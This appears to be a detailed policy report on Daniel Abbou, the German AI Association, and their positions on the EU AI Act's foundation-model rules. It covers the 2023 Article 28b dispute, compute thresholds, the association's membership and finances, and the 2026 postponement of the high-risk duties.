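# Daniel Abbou and the German AI Association on the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models

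## Who Daniel Abbou is, whom he speaks for, and what the AI Act regulates

Daniel Abbou is the managing director of the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association), which represents German AI companies, most of them start-ups and small firms. He has spent much of his time there arguing about the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In 2023 Abbou argued that the European Parliament's rules for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, would help large US companies by burdening European developers with compliance costs and liability. How much weight that argument deserves depends partly on who the association's members are, because the same rule can cost some members money and save money for others.

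### Career and offices

Abbou started as a television and radio journalist covering new technologies, according to the biography printed with his *Wird der AI Act zum Innovationsmotor oder zur Innovationsbremse?* ("Will the AI Act drive innovation or slow it down?", 2024), a guest article for the German actuaries' association. He then worked as a spokesman in several finance and economics ministries. One of his employers was Ulrich Nußbaum, a finance senator (a minister in a German city-state) who later became state secretary in the federal economics ministry. Abbou was also deputy government spokesman in the state of Baden-Württemberg during Premier Winfried Kretschmann's first cabinet. He later founded AI Hub Europe and advised politicians and companies on AI, according to IDS Imaging's speaker profile, *Daniel Abbou*. He has been managing director of the German AI Association since 1 May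 2020.

A conference biography, Rise of AI's *Daniel Abbou*, lists his duties as political and press communication and support for funding projects. He therefore speaks as a professional communicator, while the association's detailed legal arguments tend to come from Robert Kilian, a lawyer on its board. Abbou's funding work matters because a company that the association owns receives a good deal of public money for AI projects.

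Abbou has also been president of the European AI Forum, a non-profit network of national AI associations that lobbies in Brussels. The German association describes itself as the network's initiator in KI Bundesverband's *European Policy*. Green Transition's *Daniel Abbou*, an undated speaker biography, gives his title as president. He held the office on 10 December 2023, according to the European AI Forum's press statement of that date, *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023), and still held it in November 2025, according to the forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025). It is unclear when he took office or whether he remains president, as the June issue of the forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) names no president.

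In December 2023 the forum had member organisations in nine countries and represented more than 2,000 AI entrepreneurs, a broader and more varied group than the German association. In June 2026 the Commission appointed both bodies to its AI Act Advisory Forum, where 174 experts and organisations advise on how to apply the law.

### The association's members and money

The association's members elect a board, whose chair leads the association politically while Abbou runs its office. Jörg Bienert and Rasmus Rothe both kept their seats in the November 2021 election (KI Bundesverband, 2021). Bienert was president in January 2024 (KI Bundesverband, *Stefanie Baade wird stv. Geschäftsführerin*, 2024). In November 2025 the members elected Rothe, co-founder of the AI venture studio Merantix, as chair (KI Bundesverband, 2025).

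By its own count, the association grew from about 450 member companies in April 2024 to more than 590 in November 2025. In its entry in the lobby register of the German parliament (the Bundestag), Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it reported 635 members on 31 May 2026: 569 organisations and 66 individuals. Two weeks later, it claimed more than 650 companies in a press release, KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). That number may come from adding the 19 members of its subsidiary to the 635, which gives 654. Since that total includes individuals, a figure somewhat under 600 companies is safer.

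Large companies could not join the association until 2026. The members changed the statutes in November 2025, and in June 2026 the association admitted its first corporate members, including the engine maker DEUTZ and the retailer Tchibo. To join, a large company must have its own AI department with at least ten full-time employees. During the 2023 dispute, the association's members were therefore AI firms, not the big industrial companies that use AI.

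The association's money is split between itself and a charitable company it wholly owns, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz (AKI). Abbou manages AKI with Valentina Kerst, and the company has its own entry in the lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Most sums in the register appear in bands of €10,000.

| 2025 | Association | Subsidiary (AKI) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on lobbying | €70,001–80,000 | €70,001–80,000 |
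| Full-time posts in lobbying | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Membership dues | €180,001–190,000 | €150,001–160,000 |
| Public grants | none above €10,000 | six, about €1.6 million together |
| Gifts | none | €180,001–190,000 |
| Members (31 May 2026) | 635 | 19 |

On paper the association has little money. Its dues average roughly €300 per member, about what one would expect from a body of small firms. Its subsidiary is much richer and gets most of its income from public funds. The largest grant, just under €1 million, came from a federal programme for coal regions and supports an AI campus called AI Village. Smaller EU grants went to projects on European language models, which the association also promotes through its LEAM campaign. All the subsidiary's donations came from the KI Stiftung Heilbronn, and three large companies (REWE Digital, Kühne & Nagel and Claas) each paid more than a tenth of the subsidiary's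 dues. The grants are for named projects rather than lobbying, but they give the group its own stake in public spending on AI, which Abbou's 2024 article wants increased substantially.

The two lobbying figures cannot safely be added together to give about €150,000 and two full-time posts, because they may overlap. The subsidiary lobbies on the association's behalf as well as its own, under a mandate for which it received €0 in 2025. Both entries list Abbou among the people who do the lobbying, and both bodies work from the same room in Berlin. They may have divided the costs between them, or each may have counted some of the same costs, so the true total could be anywhere from about €70,000 to €160,000. The staffing numbers also look rough, since the subsidiary reported 2.2 posts for 2024 on lower spending of €60,001–70,000, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*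 (2025). The register covers only lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so it may omit work in Brussels, where most of the AI Act took shape. These figures describe a small operation two years after the 2023 campaign and do not measure the campaign itself.

### What the AI Act regulates

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated uses of AI according to how much harm each could cause. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and it left most other software alone. The heavy duties applied to high-risk systems, meaning AI applications in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. The provider, meaning the company that puts such a system on the market, has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation,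 make human oversight possible and, before selling it, show that it complies with the law.

The 2021 draft sorted systems by purpose, which fits foundation models badly because they have no single purpose. A developer trains such a model on broad data, and other companies then adapt it or build it into many different products. (The final Act uses the term general-purpose AI models, or GPAI models; the association treats the two terms as synonyms.) Few politicians worried about this mismatch until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In his 2024 article, Abbou called the release the AI industry's "iPhone moment" and wrote that it had markedly increased interest in European regulation.

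In a hypothetical case, a developer in California trains a language model. A start-up in Munich with twenty employees pays for access to the model and builds a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. The start-up and the supermarket are both downstream companies, meaning that they build someone else's model into a product or use such a product in their business. Under the 2021 draft, the start-up has the main obligations because it is the provider of a high-risk system. The supermarket has lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use. The Californian developer has no duties unless it sells a hiring tool itself.

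Suppose the start-up has to show that its tool does not push women's applications down the list. Such a bias may come from the model's training data, which the start-up has never seen and the developer has no duty to describe. This is the argument for placing duties on the developer, since only the developer can look inside the model or change how it was made. The argument against is that the developer cannot foresee every use. Having to guard against all of them would add costs to every model, even those that customers use only to draft advertisements, and large companies can absorb these costs more easily than small ones.

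Abbou takes the second side. In the 2024 article he complained that the finished Act had in places become blanket regulation of a technology, when he wanted rules based on applications and their risks. He also said in the same article that Europe needs AI rules, provided they are workable and address real risks.

The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, each prepared a version of the Commission's draft of the Act. Representatives of all three institutions then negotiated a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, the last of which ended in December 2023. The rules for foundation models that Abbou attacked were in the Parliament's version.

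A few members, like the Californian developer, build foundation models. One is Black Forest Labs, whose co-founder Andreas Blattmann joined the board in November 2025. Most members resemble the Munich start-up, and the example of hiring software is relevant to them. Annika von Mutius, another board member, co-founded the recruitment-technology start-up Empion. Abbou's figures suggest how common it is to depend on other companies' models. He cited a 2023 study by LEAM which found that about 73 percent of the foundation models on the market came from the United States and another 15 percent from China.

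Duties on a model's developer can help a company like the Munich start-up, because the model would come with the documentation the company needs for its own compliance. The same duties are a burden for members that train models. An association with both kinds of member can oppose such duties in good faith, for instance because it believes start-ups are better off with European suppliers to choose from. But that argument depends on how the market develops, and a downstream member could reasonably prefer to have the documentation.

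It is also uncertain how many members face the high-risk duties. Kilian (2026) gave the highest estimates in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, a written statement for the Bundestag's digital committee. He wrote that 20 to 40 percent of companies' AI systems may count as high-risk. He drew on a paper he had co-written, a 2022 survey by the association and a study by the appliedAI Institute, so two of the three sources come from the association or its board. His statement that many members have neither a large compliance budget nor a legal department is easier to accept.

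### Whose words are whose

Abbou is named in several documents in which he makes no argument. He is the press contact on the association's releases of November 2025 and June 2026, but the first quotes only Rothe, and the second quotes Rothe and Vanessa Just, a deputy managing director. The lobby register lists him as a legal representative of both bodies, but this does not mean he wrote their policy descriptions.

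The 2024 article is the firmest evidence of what he thinks, since it carries his byline, but he often writes in the plural or states what is clear "for the KI Bundesverband", so it is also an official position. Direct quotations are the next best evidence. He gave some of the most useful ones as president of the European AI Forum, speaking for associations from several countries. They concern the political agreement of December 2023, the Commission's strategy for AI adoption in European AI Forum (2025), and the Digital Omnibus, the November 2025 package in which the Commission proposed amending the AI Act. His two roles are not clearly separate, though. The European AI Forum statement on the Digital Omnibus refers to long-standing demands of the "AI Federal Association", a literal translation of KI Bundesverband, which suggests that somebody adapted a German text.

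This report attributes Kilian's Bundestag statement to Kilian himself, although he wrote it as a board member and describes the association's members in it. It also attributes Bienert's 2023 statements as president to Bienert, and position papers without a named author to the association. Because Abbou heads the office that issues these papers, they are good evidence of the positions he had to defend in public, but weaker evidence of how he would have put them himself.

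## The 2023 dispute over rules for foundation models

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). A new Article 28b imposed duties on every developer of a foundation model, however its customers used the model. In December 2022 the governments in the Council had instead wanted to extend the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and to settle the details later. The association opposed both versions in its July position paper, *Towards the finish line* (KI Bundesverband, 2023), but concentrated on the Parliament's, which it expected to dominate the trilogues.

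### What Article 28b required

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, reprinted the article in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). Before putting a model on the EU market, its developer had to:

- identify and reduce the dangers it could reasonably foresee for people's health, safety and basic rights, for the environment, and for democracy and the rule of law, and document whatever risks remained;
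- train only on data whose sources it had examined for suitability and bias;
- keep the model adequately predictable, interpretable, correctable, safe and secure throughout its life, and test this with independent experts;
- make the model's energy consumption measurable and, once standards existed, reduce it;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let downstream companies meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
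- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text, images or video, also had to tell people they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against unlawful content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The article made no exception for small developers or for models released free of charge. It did not cover companies that only used someone else's model, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains, though the high-risk duties could still apply to them.

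Others also found this heavy. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, had examined the draft in May for a Bundestag hearing. In *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, Hacker (2023) wrote that the risk clause in effect treated every foundation model as a high-risk system, so developers would have to manage hypothetical risks that might never arise. He warned that rules only large developers could follow would concentrate the market further. Lawyers writing in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* thought that models such as GPT-3 would probably have to leave the market at once if the May draft were in force.

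### Abbou's reply and the open letter

On the day of the vote, Abbou said in a press release from KI Bundesverband (2023) that the Parliament's rules would burden European AI companies with additional and "dangerously high" compliance costs and considerable liability risks. He said the rules would acutely endanger the emergence of European foundation models and so would only give large US technology companies a further competitive advantage. He gave no figures and did not explain which liability he meant.

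In the same release the association proposed a general duty to label content made by generative AI. Labelling takes little effort and helps readers who want to know whether a photograph is real, but the duty would have been a very weak replacement for Article 28b. It would not help the hypothetical Munich start-up with its hiring tool, because a label on the output contains no information about the training data.

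Abbou soon signed a stronger statement, the open letter *Artificial Intelligence*, which drew about 160 signatories after the vote, most of them heads of companies. They repeated the complaint about costs and liability and predicted that companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw. But they also wrote that a duty of care in development, standard labelling and safety testing before release were requirements "that must be enforced". They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert EU body to work out the details. Bienert, Rothe, Hacker and three co-founders of Mistral, the French model developer, also signed, but nobody from Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, did. Yann LeCun's signature is hard to square with Abbou's prediction about who would gain, because LeCun was chief AI scientist of Meta, one of the large US technology companies.

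No press interview with Abbou from autumn 2023 appears to be available, so there are few published statements by him on the dispute, and the main sources for its later stages are papers from the association and the European AI Forum.

### From labelling to outside testing

The July paper lists Abbou as an author and Hacker as an outside contributor. In it, the association accepted several duties for developers: reasonable transparency and data governance, standard tests supervised by a certification authority, cybersecurity tests, and documentation that authorities could ask to see. Together these duties went well beyond labelling, although the association did not promise the documentation to customers. Companies using the models would have high-risk duties only if they deliberately chose a high-risk use.

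Jonas Andrulis, founder and chief executive of Aleph Alpha, made the most substantial objection to Article 28b, calling it an inappropriate shift of responsibility up the supply chain. He argued that a developer cannot reduce risks, judge bias in its data or prevent unlawful content without knowing how its customers intend to use the model. He had raised a related problem in May, when he asked in his written evidence to the Bundestag, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, how a small company could demonstrate that it had reduced risks to health, the environment and democracy. He said it would have to hire or buy expertise in each field, at a cost nobody could foresee.

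Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, rejected the argument from unknown uses at a press briefing on 7 December, recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023). She said that a technology with so many uses that nobody can foresee the risks is high-risk by definition. She compared developers to suppliers of clay, who do not know whether a customer will make a vase or an ashtray but must still ensure that the clay is not poisonous.

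Both have a point, because Article 28b mixed different kinds of duty. Andrulis is right that whether a model ranks job applicants fairly depends on the tool around it. But a developer can describe its training data, test the model's security and report evaluation results without knowing the final use. Most of the duties the association proposed in July are of this kind.

By autumn the Parliament had dropped the idea of equal duties for all foundation models. Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed three tiers: transparency duties for every model, stricter duties for "very capable" ones, and further duties for systems with very many users. It wanted to identify very capable models by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. On 24 October the forum responded jointly with three companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation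 of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), they did not oppose tiers in principle but rejected the FLOP threshold as neither adequate nor practical.

Their technical case was partly mistaken. They treated FLOP as a speed, operations per second, but the threshold refers to the total number of operations in a training run. They also denied any correlation between computation and capability, although models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. In December, Hacker defended the measure as a stand-in until researchers have better tests, and as a presumption that regulators could set aside. The complaint that a fixed number would soon need updating was sounder.

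The forum and the companies wanted to replace the threshold with a distinction between open and closed models. All developers would document their models and carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Those that kept their model closed would have to submit it to outside red-teamers before release and to independent auditors afterwards, and give downstream companies the information they needed.

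This went well beyond what the association had offered in June. It also fits poorly with the aim of protecting small European developers. A FLOP threshold exempts small developers automatically, whereas the forum's scheme would make a small company with a closed model pay for outside testing. Meta, which Hacker named among the leading publishers of open models, could have avoided this requirement. Daniel Privitera, who headed the Berlin research centre KIRA, argued instead for strict rules for only the strongest models in an interview with Visser (2023), in *AI Act*. Negotiators kept a computing threshold in the final law.

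### Germany, France and Italy change course

The tiered approach seemed close to agreement after the trilogue of 24 October. At a Council working-group meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November, which Agence Europe summarised in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, not in the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets covering their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches.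 A day later the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties.

Jascha Bareis, a researcher on technology policy, attacked the three governments' plan in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). He thought it consisted of lofty principles that nobody outside the company would check and nobody could enforce. Hacker made the same point, citing Elon Musk's withdrawal of Twitter from a voluntary code he no longer liked. Bareis overstated the case a little, since the plan did allow for sanctions eventually. But a developer that faces no penalty for a first breach has little reason to spend money on avoiding one.

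#### How much influence Aleph Alpha had

Some of Aleph Alpha's lobbying is on record. Andrulis gave evidence to the Bundestag in May. The federal Lobbyregister shows that the company registered on 17 August 2023 and reported spending €30,001–40,000 on lobbying that year, with about a third of a full-time post. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that Andrulis was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg in August, where he met the whole government. The group also described company papers, obtained by another watchdog, LobbyControl, in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models. This became the German government's position. After a meeting with French and Italian officials and industry in October, the economics minister, Robert Habeck, called for innovation-friendly rules that would cover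 general-purpose AI.

The claim that the government changed its position because of Aleph Alpha is an inference. Bareis and Taylor Wessing both wrote that the governments acted under pressure from national AI companies, but neither cited a document or an official as evidence. Wachter only supposed that strong lobbying led to the change. Hacker thought it was no accident that the countries with promising developers wanted low requirements, but he also suspected that the governments hoped to show investors that Europe stood for more than regulation.

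The shared wording proves little, because many others were making the same argument. The Commission's original draft had regulated applications, and Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, backed the three governments, arguing that developers cannot foresee how customers will use their models. Aleph Alpha had access to ministers and got much of what it asked for, but how far that access changed their minds is unknown. The company said in a December press release that it had always favoured moderate regulation (Aleph Alpha, 2023).

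### The conflict inside the membership

The association supported the three governments only in part. In a statement of 30 November, which does not mention Abbou, the German AI Association (2023) agreed with them that the law should concentrate on high-risk applications. It again rejected FLOP tiers and wanted to leave copyright to existing law, as its model-developing members wished. But it asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for developers, so that downstream companies would receive enough documentation to comply with the law and manage their liability. Bitkom had sided with the governments without this reservation. DIHK, the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, was closer to the association and wanted a middle course with transparency duties for foundation models as well.

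The association explained its reservation by pointing to its membership. It wrote that companies that deploy other firms' models outnumber those that build them and are often small businesses with little money for compliance. Sina Youn of super.ai, one such company, which extracts information from documents, had already described the problem in the July paper. She said that super.ai depended heavily on OpenAI when it used GPT-4 and could only hope that OpenAI would do what the law required on time. She asked whether super.ai would have to stop using the model if it suspected that OpenAI would not, and who would be liable.

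Lighter duties for developers would not remove the Munich start-up's high-risk duties. Without documentation, it would have to test the model from outside, where it could observe answers but not their causes, and accept liability for faults it could not find. Hundreds of other start-ups would repeat the same tests on the same model. Hacker called the governments' economic reasoning naive because their approach would protect a handful of developers but burden the much larger number of firms that build on those developers' models.

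Some downstream costs are large relative to the companies' size. A small firm that launches a single AI product could face about €300,000 in compliance costs, according to Commission data cited in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*. German AI start-ups had three employees on average, according to a survey that Tina Klüwer, of the Berlin start-up centre K.I.E.Z., mentioned in the July paper. Only high-risk products would bring the full cost, but a firm of that size could hardly pay it.

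The liability argument in the association's November statement conflicts with Abbou's June claim that too many rules would strengthen the large US companies. The association warned that if developers don't have to give their customers documentation, customers will prefer suppliers that can promise to cover their legal costs, and only rich developers can afford such promises. Too few rules could therefore also strengthen the large US companies.

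### Testing the argument about US companies

Abbou never published his argument at length. With the help of Andrulis's evidence and the July paper, it can be spelled out as follows:

1. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more on a small developer than on a large one.
2. European developers are small.
3. The rules would therefore entrench the large US companies.

The best published figures on the cost of Article 28b come from The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules and set out to show that compliance was cheap. The totals below, in euros, are the sums of its figures for internal evaluations, outside evaluations, and documentation and quality management combined.

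| Computation used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Compliance as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

These numbers support the claim about fixed costs. The investment grows 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compliance cost less than doubles, so the developer of the smallest model pays about nineteen times as large a share of its investment.

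It is debatable whether 1.34 percent is "dangerously high". Hacker cited the estimate at the December briefing and thought the cost proportionate. He argued that anyone who can spend €60 million on a model can spend another one percent on making it safer, and that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford it too, since serious developers already do much of the work.

The percentage depends heavily on its assumptions. The Future Society used San Francisco salaries for the evaluators, two to three times the European level, which raises the estimated cost of compliance. But it also assumed that every developer spends €41 million on wages, half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022, and buys its chips instead of renting them. Both assumptions inflate the investment and so lower the percentage. If wages were left out of the investment, compliance for the smallest model in the table would come to about 4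 percent of the remainder, and the share would be higher for a company that rents its chips. The estimate also leaves out liability and the copyright summary.

Even a few percent in added costs would not stop a developer working at that scale. The burden is much more serious for a company that trains a specialised model for, say, €3 million, because the flat €360,000 that The Future Society allowed for documentation and quality management would alone add 12 percent. Article 28b had no lower limit, so Abbou's complaint was reasonable for developers of this size, though the tiered approach largely addressed it.

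European developers were small. Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million by May 2023, which Andrulis said was three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI's capital. The Future Society found six private companies with models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, none of them European. By November, Aleph Alpha had announced funding commitments of about $500 million, so compliance costs of €0.8 million would have been less than 0.2 percent of that amount. Hacker compared the €0.8 million with the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

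The conclusion that the rules would entrench US companies is the weakest part of the argument. American developers selling in Europe faced the same duties, and the gap in capital was so much larger than any estimate of compliance costs that dropping the rules would hardly have narrowed it. Bienert and Andrulis argued that large foreign companies welcome strict regulation because it keeps competitors out. But Bareis described Meta and Alphabet as determined to weaken the rules for foundation models, which would be odd if they expected to benefit from strict rules.

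The worry has support outside the industry. At a briefing in January 2024, Björn Ommer, who leads a computer-vision research group at the University of Munich, feared that vague rules could shield companies with large legal departments from competition, according to the transcript Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024). Andrulis had similarly told the Bundestag that customers were already anticipating the future law in contract negotiations and that the courts might take years to settle what its terms meant. A small company can budget for a known expense more easily than it can wait years for a judgment. This is a better argument than the one about compliance costs, although it supports clearer duties, not necessarily fewer. At the same briefing, Hacker said that compliance costs were no problem for start-ups building top models but a considerable hurdle for small and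 medium-sized firms, especially in high-risk fields. Most of the association's members are closer to the second group.

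## From the December 2023 deal to the postponement of 2026

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December 2023. They kept binding rules for foundation models (called GPAI models in the final text) but reserved the heaviest duties for the most capable ones. Much of what Article 28b would have required of every developer now applies to only a few, and the rules for these models leave out some requirements entirely, such as a quality management system.

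### What the final Act requires of model developers

Every developer that puts a GPAI model on the EU market must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request;
- give downstream companies the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
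- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Under the Act, this means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Developers of a model that poses a systemic risk must also evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

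The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria listed in an annex, such as the number of business users.

Whether a model crosses the line is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in the training data. About two of the six go into computing the model's prediction and four into working out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

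6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about one twenty-fourth of the threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it.

For European developers at the time, this removed most of the danger that Abbou had described in June 2023. The Future Society had found no European company with a model above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, so none would have had the strict duties. In July the association had accepted documentation for the authorities, and in November it had asked for documentation for customers. Only the copyright duties clearly went against its wishes.

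The threshold could still affect a European company that grows, and because it is fixed, it applies to more developers as computing gets cheaper. But The Future Society estimated that such a model would cost roughly €234 million, and a developer that can afford that is no longer small.

### Welcome with reservations

The association welcomed the deal on 10 December as a step towards legal certainty and noted that its rules were in some respects lighter than those in the Parliament's version. Its press statement, *EU AI Act* (2023), quotes Kilian and Bienert but not Abbou. Kilian wanted to see how much information developers would have to pass on to downstream companies, because he thought industry would adopt AI widely only if the law divided the burden fairly. He also regretted that the negotiators had made no commitment to fund AI research. Bienert doubted that regulatory sandboxes, in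 which companies test products under an authority's supervision, would do enough to help developers reach the market. The association again rejected the FLOP threshold and found many of the additional criteria too vague.

Bitkom (2023) had been much harsher the day before. Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, called the agreement a political showpiece at the expense of business and society. He complained that it regulated GPAI models as a technology, regardless of their use, and left too little to codes of practice. The German AI Association shared the first complaint. Its milder tone may be due to having won the minimum duties for developers that it wanted, whereas Bitkom had fully backed the three governments' unsuccessful plan for self-regulation.

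In January 2024 it was uncertain whether the German government would approve the final text. The association reacted "with some astonishment" in a statement on 26 January that names no speaker (KI Bundesverband, 2024). It still had objections, particularly to the Act's definition of AI, but warned that rejecting the Act could do more damage than the law itself, because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could then leave companies uncertain for months. If the Act passed, the association wanted quick revisions. It thus preferred a law it considered flawed to no law, which contrasts with the predictions in the open letter Abbou had signed seven months earlier.

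When the Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, Abbou said that the EU had concentrated almost exclusively on regulation and now had a duty to put as much effort into investment. Otherwise, he said, the Act would go down as a missed opportunity for Germany and Europe (KI Bundesverband, *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament*, 2024). When the Council approved the Act on 21 May, he said that uniform application in all member states would decide whether it succeeded, and that differing national interpretations would only harm "our AI ecosystem" (KI Bundesverband, *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union*, 2024). He did not repeat his claim about US companies in either comment.

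### Abbou's April 2024 article and catastrophic risk

Between these two comments, Abbou published his guest article for the actuaries, *Wird der AI Act zum Innovationsmotor oder zur Innovationsbremse?* He described the Act as a compromise with elements "we can live with", but thought its high-risk and GPAI rules were disproportionate. He also warned against repeating the experience of the EU's data protection law, which authorities had applied differently.

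Some of this was the association's standard wording. Abbou's warning that Germany must not go it alone while other member states apply laxer standards closely matches an unsigned press statement of 23 January, KI Bundesverband's *Veröffentlichung des finalen Textes des AI Act* (2024). In March the association had attributed nearly the same sentences to Bienert. The shared wording is therefore weak evidence of what Abbou in particular thought. His call for a joint national effort on AI, comparable to the turn in German defence policy in 2022, and his passage about doomsday scenarios appear in neither statement and are more likely to be his own.

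Abbou complained that apocalyptic scenarios often dominated the public debate, while people overlooked how AI could relieve doctors of repetitive work or help with climate research. He ended by demanding that the EU keep "unrealistic" doomsday scenarios out of political debate. He did not say which scenarios he meant or why he thought them unrealistic.

His concern is reasonable if speculation about extreme risks leads to duties for every small developer. The final Act mostly avoids this. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention models that make it easier to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems, and models that people fail to control. The Act requires developers of the largest models to test whether their models pose these risks, rather than assuming that they do. A developer whose tests reveal no such risks has little further to do. The tests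 are affordable for developers at this scale, going by The Future Society's cost estimates for the Parliament's version.

Dismissing a scenario as unrealistic also requires evidence about what models can do, which the systemic-risk duties can produce. In March 2026 the association described as legitimate a related concern that the Act's definition of AI might miss systems that carry out tasks in many steps without continuous human instruction. It supported closing the gap, as long as the wording did not single out one kind of technology.

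Abbou sounded more optimistic in December 2024, in a joint interview with Andreas Liebl, the head of the company appliedAI. The interview appeared in *Joy of New Beginnings* (2024), a magazine from IPAI, an AI centre in Heilbronn that helps companies adopt the technology. Liebl argued that high standards could give European companies an advantage if they led to trustworthy products. Abbou agreed, and said that the Act "can be a driver of innovation and quality if we approach it correctly". He added that regulation could be a catalyst but would not transform the economy without funding for start-ups and customers willing to buy from them.

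The title of his April article asked whether the Act would drive innovation or slow it down, and he gave a conditional answer in the interview. The magazine was promoting a European approach to AI, which may have encouraged that answer. But the condition is consistent with his statements in March and May, when he said the Act's success depended on investment and uniform application.

### The postponement

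Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies expected to meet them by following harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the law's general requirements into concrete steps. The standards were late, and many national authorities were not set up on time. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the duties.

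Abbou welcomed the proposal that same day, calling it "a first ray of hope" for AI companies in Europe. In KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025), he said the Commission was responding to a long-standing demand from the association and many start-ups, and that companies would have time to adopt the standards before they faced penalties. This is his latest known public comment on the Act, although the Lobbyregister still listed him as managing director on 29 June 2026. Companies had also published open letters in 2025 asking for a pause, but it is unclear whether Abbou or the association signed any of them.

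Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would start after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available. Systems in the listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, would have six months from that decision, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would have twelve. Kilian had praised the link to the standards in November. In March 2026 the German AI Association (2026) objected to the mechanism in a 24-page statement that lists Abbou only as a contact. It argued that companies could not plan around a decision whose timing was up to the Commission. It wanted fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which would move automatically if the standards were late. That condition would have brought back some of the uncertainty, since companies would again have to guess when the standards would appear.

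In the same statement, the association took nearly the opposite approach to GPAI models. It asked the legislators to delete the 10^25 FLOP presumption, because efficient models can now match much larger ones, and to rely on the criteria in the annex instead. It had called many of those criteria too vague in December 2023, and now wanted the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to publish indicative values for them. The criteria might identify dangerous models more accurately than the presumption, but a small developer can quickly calculate its training compute, whereas it would need legal advice to judge whether its model met the criteria.

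The association took its evidence of the burden from interviews in *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study that Hacker, Kilian and J. Costas wrote for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. A mid-sized industrial AI company reported spending enormous sums on staff and consultants without improving its product. A small legal technology company counted about a thousand pages of applicable rules, more than it could study. The association called these cases representative but gave no figures, and one of the study's authors sits on the association's board. The study is harder to dismiss as lobbying because Hacker had defended duties for model developers in 2023.

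The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* by the law firm Garrigues. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk AI systems would have started. The table compares the association's requests with the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

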